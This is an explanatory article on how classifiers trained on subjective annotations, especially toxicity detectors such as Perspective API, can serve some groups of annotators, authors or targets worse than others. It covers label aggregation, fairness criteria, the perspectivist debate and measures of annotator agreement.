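# Measuring and visualising group unfairness in classifiers trained on subjective labels

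## Classifiers trained on opinions rather than facts

A classifier is a program that sorts items, such as images or online comments, into classes. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect items, ask people which class each one belongs to, and fit a statistical model to predict such answers for new items. The people who answer are annotators, one annotator's answer for one item is an annotation, and the class the developers finally record for the item is its label.

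Labels record facts in some tasks and opinions in others. An annotator who reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 has made a mistake, and a second look will usually correct it. But two people can study the same photograph with equal care and still differ on whether it is beautiful. Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019), in *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning*, class digit recognition, spam filtering and the recognition of human activities in videos as objective tasks. They class judging the violence of a video segment, the aesthetics of an image, and the sentiment or toxicity of a sentence as subjective tasks.

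Basile, Fell and colleagues argued in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) that annotators disagree even on seemingly objective tasks, and that the source may lie in the annotator, the data or the context. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that a task is subjective. Annotators may disagree about a badly written digit, but its writer had one digit in mind, so at most one of their answers is right. When they disagree about whether a comment is offensive, there may be no fact that makes one answer right.

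When people disagree about an item, a classifier that gives only one answer will match some people's opinions and not others'. If the same people lose out each time, and they share a trait such as gender or age, the classifier serves one group worse than another, even though nobody can point to a wrong label. Most research on this problem concerns toxicity detection, the automatic flagging of rude or abusive comments. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered a free toxicity-scoring service called Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day. Newspapers built it into their comment sections, and researchers used it to filter the training text of large language models and to grade the models' output. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset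 Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026.

### How many annotations become one label

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) documented each step of the usual procedure while building a classifier for personal attacks on English Wikipedia discussion pages. The procedure removes dissenting opinions at nearly every stage, starting before the main round of annotation.

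They tried several wordings of the question on a set of 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. This is good practice for a factual question, but when the question is a matter of opinion, it may also steer the project towards the part of the concept that people agree on.

The researchers then screened annotators with ten test questions whose answers they had already fixed, and excluded anyone who scored below 70%, roughly the worst 2% of contributors. But an annotator can fail such a test through carelessness or through an unusual idea of what counts as an attack, and Balayn and colleagues object that current quality checks cannot distinguish between these causes.

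At least ten annotators then judged each comment, and the researchers had to combine their answers into a label that a model could learn from. The common solution is a majority vote, in which the label that most annotators gave becomes the item's only label. A comment that six out of ten people call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten call an attack, and the four dissenting answers are discarded. *Ex Machina* dates from 2016, but *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, still calls majority vote the standard way to resolve disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, warns that it can obscure the perspectives of minorities.

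How much a majority vote leaves out depends on the task. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each annotator's answers with the majority vote on the items they had labelled, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, the majority vote on joy matched most annotators about equally well. On disgust, 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3. Some of those 27 may have been careless or misread the task, but these errors seem unlikely to account for a third of the annotators.

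Wulczyn and colleagues interpret the score from a model trained on majority votes as the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack. Even a perfect model of this kind predicts only what the majority thinks.

Testing usually does not expose the problem, because the test labels are also majority votes. Wulczyn and colleagues split their comments at random into training, development and test sets in a ratio of 3:1:1, and compared the candidate models' scores with the majority label. Such a test does not penalise a classifier for ignoring dissenters. In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) trained a toxicity classifier on majority votes. It was right 76% of the time when tested against majority votes and 70% of the time against individual annotations. They had resampled the data to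 give disputed and undisputed comments equal weight, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary data, where most comments draw little dispute. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment cannot match two annotators who contradict each other. Training on the individual annotations raised the two figures only to 77% and 71%.

Developers can keep more of the information in annotators' votes by using soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each class. If seven out of ten annotators consider a comment an attack, its label is 0.7 for "attack" and 0.3 for "not an attack". Wulczyn and colleagues trained their models on both soft labels and majority-vote labels. Soft labels helped the best model estimate how many annotators would object to a comment. They also made it slightly better at predicting the majority vote, raising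 its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment) from 95.9% to 96.6%.

A soft label does not show who dissented. Suppose ten annotators judge ten comments and every comment splits nine to one. Each annotator may have dissented once, or the same annotator may have dissented all ten times, in which case a classifier trained on these data will never reflect that person's view. The soft labels are identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires disaggregated labels, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) defines as labels that keep each annotator's input instead of collapsing it by majority vote. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) names soft and disaggregated labels as the two alternatives researchers use to preserve disagreement.

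Published datasets differ widely in how much annotation data they preserve. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the most common type of release contains a single label per item. Some datasets add the distribution of answers. Others publish each annotation under an anonymous identifier, and a few also give the annotators' backgrounds. Comparing how a classifier treats men and women among its annotators requires this background data, but datasets that include it are the hardest to share responsibly because they contain personal information.

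### The Wikipedia toxicity dataset

Much of the early work on this subject uses one dataset of that rare kind. It came from the collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation that also produced the data on personal attacks and led to Perspective API. In 2018, Balayn and colleagues counted 159,686 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in the dataset, with ten annotations per comment and 4,301 annotators in total, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. Other papers put it at 100,000 comments, so figures from different studies may not be based on the same data.

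Annotators rated each comment on a five-point scale, which researchers usually code from −2 to 2. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the wording. A "very toxic" comment is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful and "very likely to make you leave a discussion". A "toxic" comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to have that effect. The other ratings are "neither", "healthy contribution" and "very healthy contribution". The last describes a comment very likely to make "you" want to continue. For most analyses, researchers combine the two toxic ratings into one class and the other three into another.

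The scale uses the word "you", so annotators predict their own reactions, and two people can give opposite answers and both be right about themselves. Hartmann and colleagues similarly criticise Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which is also based on driving people out of a discussion. They argue that the same words repel some readers and engage others, so the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

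Balayn and colleagues give an example of a comment that exactly half of the annotators rated toxic: "The article is true, the Israeli policies are killing Arab children." A widely used version of the Wikipedia data, which Jigsaw released for a Kaggle competition, stores only one label per comment. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the label is 1 if the majority of annotators considered the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. An even split therefore gets a 0, the same label as a polite question about whether a family deserves its own article, which every annotator rated as not toxic. At least one annotator dissented on 61% of the comments, even with the scale reduced to two classes.

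The annotators could also state their age group, gender and level of education. Binns and colleagues report that 55.6% were male and 28.6% female, while the rest chose "other" or did not answer. Ages were more uneven. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) counts 1,862 annotators between 18 and 30 and only 30 over 60. Where opinions differ by age or gender, a majority vote among these annotators leans towards the opinions of younger adults and men, and any statement about annotators over 60 rests on 30 people. Balayn and Bozzon add that the project collected the data to find one valid label per comment. It did not try to balance the groups, and ten annotations per comment could not have covered every combination of age, gender and education.

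### Error rates and the standard fairness criteria

Machine learning researchers had developed fairness criteria before anyone applied them to classifiers trained on opinions. These criteria start from a confusion table, which compares the classifier's output with the label. The table below is for a classifier that flags comments as toxic.

| | Label: toxic | Label: not toxic | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
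| Classifier flags | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) | TP + FP |
| Classifier does not flag | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) | FN + TN |
| Share that the classifier flags | true positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | false positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | (TP + FP) / all comments |
| Criterion that requires this share to be equal across groups | equal opportunity; equalized odds | equalized odds | demographic parity |
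| Needs a trusted label | yes | yes | no |

Suppose 20 of 100 comments are labelled "toxic", and a classifier flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Its true positive rate is 0.75, its false positive rate is 0.10, and it flags 23% of all comments. An auditor computes these three figures for each group and compares them. Demographic parity requires only that the share of all comments flagged be the same across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

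Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the last two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their main example was lending, where the label is an event, either repayment or default. They wanted an alternative to demographic parity, which they thought had two faults. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the proportion of positive labels differs between groups. The second fault applies to toxicity classifiers too. If comments about one religion are abusive more often than comments about another, a classifier that flags equal shares of both must miss some abuse or flag some harmless comments.

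Demographic parity is still attractive where labels are doubtful, because it does not use them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, consider it especially relevant where reliable labels are hard to obtain. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions where the true label stays hidden for everyone the decision-maker rejects. It sets demographic parity aside because that measure can be estimated directly, without the missing labels.

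The other two criteria are only as good as the label they use. The textbook chapter *Classification* says that meeting such a criterion with an inadequate target "does no good". If the label is a majority vote, equal true positive rates mean the classifier reproduces the majority's positive verdicts at the same rate for both groups, whether or not the majority judged the groups alike.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of false labels on a dataset that records whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. When they relabelled a fifth of the high-income women in the training data as low-income and left the test data untouched, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they instead removed four-fifths of the women from the training data and kept the labels correct, the difference was 0.09. False labels had a much weaker effect on some of their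 other datasets. The researchers could detect the damage because they had untouched labels to test against. With opinions, if the vote that decides the labels is biased against a group, the test labels have the same bias, and some or all of the difference can go unmeasured.

The word "positive" can also mislead. In lending, the positive class is the outcome the applicant wants, but in toxicity detection it is the class that gets a comment removed. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so here it means that the classifier catches abuse equally often across groups, which matters to the people who suffer the abuse. It places no limit on false positives, which harm people whose harmless comments are removed.

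### Annotators, authors and target groups

The criteria don't specify whose group membership counts. For a loan, it can only be the applicant's, but a comment involves at least three sets of people.

The users of a moderation system are the people who read the content, and the system may match some readers' judgement better than others'. Balayn and colleagues call this unfairness opinion exclusion, where a system's outputs include its users' opinions unequally. Datasets rarely contain the opinions of actual users, so they use annotators' opinions instead. They acknowledge this substitution but don't examine how far the two populations differ. The difference could be considerable for the Wikipedia dataset, because its annotators are so young.

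Another set is the people who write comments, since a system may remove some people's writing more often than others'. Binns and colleagues mention the filtering of African American Vernacular English as a case in which moderation would directly affect a protected group. Finally, there are the groups that a comment is about or aimed at. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. One person can belong to more than one of these sets, as the writer of that sentence does by belonging to the group it mentions.

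An auditor's comparison depends on whether the groups are comment authors, the people targeted by comments, or annotators. For authors and target groups, the auditor divides the comments by group and computes the rates for each, using one label per comment. For annotators, the auditor compares different judgements of the same comment and the same classifier output. Demographic parity is then useless if two groups of annotators read the same comments, because a classifier with one output per comment flags the same share for both. True and false positive rates remain informative, and the auditor can compute them against each annotator's own annotations without first deciding who is right. In an audit of authors or target groups, somebody must still choose whose annotations decide whether a comment was toxic.

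## What it means for such a classifier to be unfair

Researchers have proposed several definitions of unfairness for classifiers trained on opinions, and a classifier can satisfy one while violating another. The definitions differ on whose judgement the classifier should match and whether everyone's judgement counts equally.

### Four definitions

Opinion exclusion is defined in terms of individual users. Balayn and colleagues call a model unfair "when its performance is unequal across its users", where performance can be accuracy or any other measure that suits the application. Balayn's earlier master's thesis, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models* (2018), starts from a stricter idea and assumes that a fair model can return every user's own annotation of every item. Under that standard, a model that gives everyone the same output is unfair if any two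 users annotate an item differently. The later definition allows such a model to make errors, provided it makes them equally often for every user.

Demographic definitions compare groups, such as men and women. When Binns and colleagues tested classifiers against each gender's annotations, they considered a classifier unfair to women to the extent that it reproduced women's collective judgement less well than men's. Groups are easier to study than individuals, who often annotate only a few items each, but a group's average can hide differences between its members. Suppose a classifier matches every man on 80% of comments, half of the women on all comments and the other half on 60%. Both groups average 80%, but the classifier serves half of the women much worse than it serves any man.

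Binns and colleagues themselves doubt that gender will often be the grouping that matters. In content moderation, they argue, a fair spread of viewpoints may matter more than the representation of protected groups. A platform may care most that its classifier does not flag liberal comments more often than conservative ones, even if few users have declared their politics. This argument rests on their claim that no classifier of offence can be neutral. People dispute where acceptable speech ends, so every classifier enforces somebody's boundary. Even if a community agreed on all the training labels, the classifier would judge future comments by past standards, and communities become both stricter and more permissive over time. Binns and colleagues conclude that no formula can determine how far a classifier must reflect each viewpoint. Measures of opinion exclusion can still show how unequal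 a classifier is, but a community has to decide how much inequality it will accept.

Whether a platform should reduce false positives or false negatives depends partly on what its community is for. Some communities want a homogeneous "safe space", while others want many kinds of people to take part. For the latter, Binns and colleagues would decide by how each error affects participation. The platform should reduce false positives if people with an under-represented view leave because it removes too much, and false negatives if they leave because of comments they find offensive.

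Recent field evidence casts some doubt on the idea that offensive comments drive users away. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, which began in November 2023, they filtered the newsfeeds of half the users to hide any post or comment with a Perspective API toxicity score of 0.70 or more. This cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but over the next 60 days those users did not visit or post measurably more than the others. But the trial doesn't rule out the case that Binns and colleagues had in mind, because its results are averages over all users and the filter removed what Perspective API rates as toxic. Readers with an unusual idea of offence may still have seen the comments that bother them.

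Another position gives priority to the people the content targets. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object that averaging labels ignores differences in what people know about a subject and in how much a model's decisions affect them. An annotator from the community under attack may recognise an insult that others miss. Fleisig and colleagues would count such experience as expertise, and they describe a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. A medical task needs annotators with medical training, whereas all members of a community should have a say in its norms. Developers who default to majority vote have chosen a point on this spectrum without saying so. Moving towards the expert end asks people from minorities to read and judge more abuse, which Fleisig and colleagues consider an undue burden if those people don't get a better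 service in return.

### What a single output rules out

A little arithmetic shows how far a classifier with one output per item must fall short of satisfying everyone. Take two groups of annotators, A and B, and a set of items with two possible labels. Let *d* be the share of items on which A's majority and B's majority give different answers, and measure the classifier's accuracy for each group against that group's majority. Where the majorities agree, one output can match both. Where they differ, it can match only one. The two accuracies therefore sum to at most

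2(1 − *d*) + *d* = 2 − *d*.

Suppose the majorities differ on 20 of 100 comments, so *d* = 0.2. The accuracies cannot sum to more than 1.8, so if they are equal, neither can exceed 0.9.

| Classifier | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A's answer on every disputed comment | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Gives each group's answer on half of the disputed comments | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
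| Gives B's answer on every disputed comment | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Tosses a coin for all 100 comments (expected result) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Any classifier that is right about all 80 undisputed comments reaches the limit. Beyond it, more data or a better model cannot help, and the developers can only decide how to divide the remaining errors between the groups. Equal performance means 0.90 for each group. If the comments target group B, giving its judgement priority means 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B. A majority vote tends to produce the opposite result when A supplies most of the annotators.

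A classifier can also be equally accurate for two groups but harm them in different ways. Suppose the majorities of groups A and B agree that 10 of the 100 comments are toxic and 70 are harmless, but only B's majority considers the other 20 toxic. A classifier that flags the 10 agreed toxic comments and half of the disputed 20 is 90% accurate for both groups. But group A loses 10 comments that its majority considers harmless, while group B still sees 10 of the 30 comments that its majority considers toxic.

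Equalized odds, which compares true and false positive rates separately, would reveal this difference, but no useful classifier can satisfy it here. Suppose the classifier flags shares *p*, *q* and *r* of the agreed toxic, disputed and agreed harmless comments. The true positive rate is *p* for A and (10*p* + 20*q*)/30 for B, which are equal only if *p* = *q*. The false positive rate is (20*q* + 70*r*)/90 for A and *r* for B, which are equal only if *q* = *r*. The classifier would therefore have to flag the same share of toxic, disputed and harmless comments, so its flags would not help to tell them apart. This happens because one group is stricter throughout. If each group had objected to a different 10 of the 20 disputed comments, flagging half of each 10 would have equalised both rates.

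The limit of 2 − *d* also holds for any two individuals who disagree on a share *d* of the items. If all annotators have judged the same items, no single set of outputs can have a higher average accuracy across them than the majority vote, because it matches the most annotators on each item. But it may still disagree with every annotator on many items. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. None of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases, so even a perfect copy of the majority would have contradicted each radiologist on at least 11%.

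### Objections to equal accuracy

The coin toss in the table treats both groups equally but is useless to both. Balayn and colleagues note that a model "could be totally fair and inaccurate", so they report average performance alongside the measure of inequality. This reveals the coin toss's poor performance, but developers still have to decide what to do when the two measures conflict. Suppose group A is four times as large as group B and everyone shares the opinion of their own group's majority. Changing the accuracies from 1.00 for A and 0.80 for B to 0.90 for both then lowers average accuracy across users from 0.96 to 0.90. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much one values equality relative to total accuracy.

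Developers can avoid the conflict by giving different users different outputs. Balayn and colleagues propose predicting one label for each combination of item and user, so that a system could hide a comment from a child and show it to an adult. Coarse versions already exist. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools for hate against disabled people, describes how creators on the streaming site Twitch can filter categories such as slurs and sexual content.

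In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) tested a finer version on 100 annotators from a hate speech dataset. They built a profile of each annotator's sensitivities and used a language model to predict which comments that person would call hateful. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly flagged comments. The score was 61.8% with a single profile averaged over all 100 people and 74.5% with personal profiles, and a system of several cooperating models reached 81.5%. That system missed 2 of the 752 comments that annotators had called hateful, but flagged 311 of the 950 that they had not. Personal outputs remove the limit of 2 − *d*, but the classifier can still mispredict a person's judgements.

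Personal outputs may also isolate users. Some participants who set up their own filters in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) half-jokingly feared building an "echo chamber". Balayn and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing that systems that always ignore minority opinions reinforce filter bubbles. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) identifies another risk using a theoretical model. If a platform shows posts mainly to like-minded readers, authors from a political minority expect less backlash, which can encourage both the civil and the toxic ones to post.

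*Burst* (2025), which presents a design for connected online communities, replies that there is no strong evidence yet that echo chambers cause polarisation, and that most social media users see more news from across the political divide than non-users do. This answers only part of the worry, because polarisation is not the only possible harm. How much a personal filter isolates someone probably depends on what it hides. A filter trained by a user who finds every opposing view toxic will remove those views, while a filter for slurs need not.

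Gajewska and colleagues also point out that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the victims of abuse. They suggest that platforms keep enforcing a baseline for severe cases, and that users be able to subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society organisations instead of training their own. Subscribers would not have to label abuse themselves, but they would hand some of the decisions back to someone else.

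The hardest objection to requiring equal accuracy is that some annotators are prejudiced. If an annotator dissents because they think a racial slur is harmless, the classifier must still match that person as often as it matches anyone else. Developers cannot solve this by discarding dissenters, because the majority may be prejudiced. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, which is distance from the average, from prejudice, and note that researchers often confuse the two. If an annotator far from the average understands the target community better than the others do, the average may be the prejudiced answer.

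Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that annotations are not all equally valid, because some always result from error or inattention. They propose training and testing models on the preferences of the users who have to agree with the decisions. However, removing careless answers does not remove sincere prejudice, which the users may share.

Fleisig and colleagues want developers to state openly which disagreements they will accept. "Painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels for a painting of a bird, but "cat" is not. Deciding which labels are reasonable is much harder for hate speech, and *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of diverse viewpoints, still lists selecting "valid" perspectives among the field's open challenges. Developers who make that decision have begun to write a policy, and must then choose whether annotators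 should apply it or give their own opinions.

### Asking for opinions or applying a policy

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these two approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief that the developers have set out in written guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior. A researcher who studies attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive annotation, and a company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

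To illustrate the difference, the researchers had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They divided the people at random into three groups of 20 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
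| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines produced high agreement, but a short definition did not. People who received only the definition disagreed roughly as much as those who gave their personal view, and on similar posts, so they probably relied on their own opinions. The Wikipedia annotators also had only a short description of each rating, so their annotations are best treated as opinions too.

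Dissent means something different under each approach. In a descriptive dataset, it may be a mistake or a sincere difference of belief, which is what the researchers want to record. Low agreement there shows at most that the task is subjective. In a prescriptive dataset, dissent means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and either problem needs correcting. Opinion exclusion makes sense as a complaint only about descriptive datasets, because an annotator who was asked to apply a policy and got it wrong has not recorded an opinion that the classifier could exclude.

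Prescriptive annotation moves the question of fairness earlier, to when somebody chooses the policy. Röttger and colleagues see this as an advantage because people can read written guidelines and object to them, but they also warn that the process may disregard minorities who take no part in it. Guidelines also leave some room for personal judgement, because they have gaps and annotators' prejudices may affect how they apply the rules. If one group's annotations still differ from another's, an auditor would want to know which rule the groups read differently. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record the guideline behind each label, so the auditor cannot find this out from the dataset.

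Pursuing high agreement among annotators can also make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified television violence using a detailed scheme designed for agreement. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. For subjective concepts, Kraus and Kroll prefer to rely on annotators' own understanding.

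But descriptive annotation is expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, drawn from the population of interest. One study they cite recruited 641 annotators but could have them judge only 15 examples. The Wikipedia data has ten annotators per comment, far below Röttger and colleagues' estimate.

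### Perspectivism and its critics

Much of the research that treats disagreement as information is called perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), places it within the descriptive paradigm. Perspectivists want to avoid what Cabitza and colleagues describe as legitimising the majority's opinion by presenting it as seemingly objective advice.

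They distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many annotations per item but may still combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the annotations while training or testing the model. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also describes the weak version as ending in a single label, but *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) describes it as preserving disaggregated labels. Neither version guarantees equal treatment, because a model can learn from every annotation and still give everyone the same output, in which case the limit of 2 − *d* still applies.

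Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, object that its models typically produce a single output, which researchers can judge only by comparing it with an aggregated label. They also think perspectivist researchers too rarely say whose views should take priority. Personalisation does not avoid that question, in their view, because somebody must still decide when it is appropriate. A system that adapts to each user may, for instance, support misinformation that the user already believes.

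Valette (2024), an outside critic of perspectivism, argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that the approach confuses sincerity with truth. An annotation may express what a person honestly thinks and still be a poor reading of the text. This objection is serious when a task has a right answer, but less serious for the Wikipedia toxicity question, where annotators need only report their own reactions honestly. Valette also complains that perspectivism makes discrimination visible and measurable instead of fighting it. An audit needs that visibility, although a platform can measure a gap for years without closing it.

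His remaining criticism concerns the annotators' work, which he compares to a production line. It is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and it can repeatedly expose people to harmful content. Keeping every annotation does not change these conditions, and it makes the data harder to interpret, because a tired or distressed annotator may give answers that reflect the working conditions more than any settled opinion. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and they list separating these from subjectivity as an open problem.

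## Measuring who disagrees with whom, and telling opinion from error

Dissenting annotations are easy to count, but telling sincere opinions from errors requires further evidence, such as who the annotators are or how they answer the same question a second time.

### Three measures of disagreement

In her thesis on the Wikipedia toxicity data, Balayn used three scores to describe disagreement. An annotator's average disagreement rate (ADR) is the share of their annotations that differ from the majority vote. Item ambiguity is how evenly an item's annotators split. Annotation popularity is the share of an item's annotations that match a given annotation. The table below applies these scores to five imaginary annotators who each judge four comments as toxic (T) or not toxic (N).

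| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Eve | Majority vote | Share in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | N | N | N | N | N | N | 1.0 |
| Comment 2 | T | T | T | T | N | T | 0.8 |
| Comment 3 | T | T | T | N | N | T | 0.6 |
| Comment 4 | N | N | T | N | T | N | 0.6 |
| ADR | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | | |

Eve differs from the majority on three of her four annotations, so her ADR is 0.75. Comments 3 and 4 are the most ambiguous, because their annotators split three to two, the most even split possible among five people. Balayn measures ambiguity by the share in the last column, so, confusingly, a high "ambiguity" score means that a comment is clear. On comment 2, each T has a popularity of 0.8 and Eve's N has a popularity of 0.2. Popularity also shows dissent on individual comments, which ADR averages across an annotator's work. Chloe has a low ADR, but her T on comment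 4 has a popularity of only 0.4.

All of these scores depend on who else took part. Ana's ADR is 0 partly because her own vote counts towards the majority, and without it comment 3 would be a tie. This effect shrinks as more people judge each item. ADR also depends on which comments an annotator receives, and how many. Someone who dissents 15% of the time has a 4% chance of matching the majority on 20 comments in a row, and would then have an ADR of 0.

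### Agreement within and between groups

The share of matching annotations is a poor measure of agreement when one answer dominates. If two annotators each call a random 5% of comments toxic without reading any, they will still agree on about 90% of comments. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is how often two annotations of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two annotations drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It works with any number of annotators and answer options.

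In the imaginary data, each comment has ten pairs of annotators. No pair disagrees on comment 1, four disagree on comment 2, and six disagree on each of the other two, so the observed disagreement is 16 of 40 pairs, or 0.40. The 20 annotations consist of 9 Ts and 11 Ns. Of the 190 possible pairs of annotations, 99 contain one T and one N, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.52 = 0.23. The five annotators match the majority three-quarters of the time, but their alpha is much closer to 0 (chance) than to 1 (perfect agreement).

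*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same calculation to compare groups. It computes alpha within a group, and then a cross-group version that pairs members only with outsiders. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe belong to one group and Dan and Eve to another. Alpha is 0.69 within the trio and 0.08 between the groups, so the trio seems to share a point of view. Dan and Eve do not, as their alpha is −0.17. They both oppose the majority on comment 3 but contradict each other on comments 2 and 4. Two people can both dissent from the majority without sharing an opinion, so a high ADR does not identify a group.

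Prabhakaran and colleagues divide agreement within a group by its members' agreement with outsiders to get a "group association index". An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. An index below 1 means the reverse, which suggests that the trait defining the group is not what divides people. The ratio becomes unstable when agreement with outsiders is close to zero. For the trio, the index is almost 9, based on only four comments.

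To check whether an index could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, leave the annotations as they are, and recompute the index many times. If very few shuffles produce a value as extreme as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. Standard significance tests would be misleading because they assume independent data points, whereas here each annotator supplies many annotations and many annotators judge the same item.

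### How far demographics explain disagreement

They tried this method on datasets including DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 123 annotators, based in the United States, rated every conversation, and the researchers kept 104 annotators after quality checks. The groups therefore saw the same items and differ only in their opinions and habits.

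Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Latine annotators agreed slightly more with one another (0.215) than with everyone else (0.189). Combinations of race and gender differed more, with an index of 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. White men were also unusually lenient, calling conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. But there were only nine White men and nine Asian women. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for testing many groups, only two of the DICES results remained significant: the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with outsiders.

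Which group appears most cohesive also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine annotators were the most cohesive racial group by alpha, but White annotators were significantly more cohesive than the others by the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer. This is probably because alpha adjusts for a group's preference for one answer and the simple share does not.

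Geography had a clearer effect. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' other dataset, D3, 4,309 people in eight world regions rated the offensiveness of 4,554 social media comments. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, with Sub-Saharan Africa the highest at 1.36. The over-50s in the "Sinosphere" reached 2.2, but mainly because they agreed so little with outsiders (0.061), as their agreement with one another was a modest 0.137. No group's internal alpha exceeded 0.24 in either dataset, so members of even the most cohesive groups disagreed a great deal.

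A much larger survey shows which kinds of people are stricter. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 US residents to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed for 85% of the comments. That figure is higher than it would be for ordinary comments, because the researchers oversampled comments that people had disagreed about in a pilot study. It also counts a one-point difference as disagreement.

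They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person rates a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
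| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

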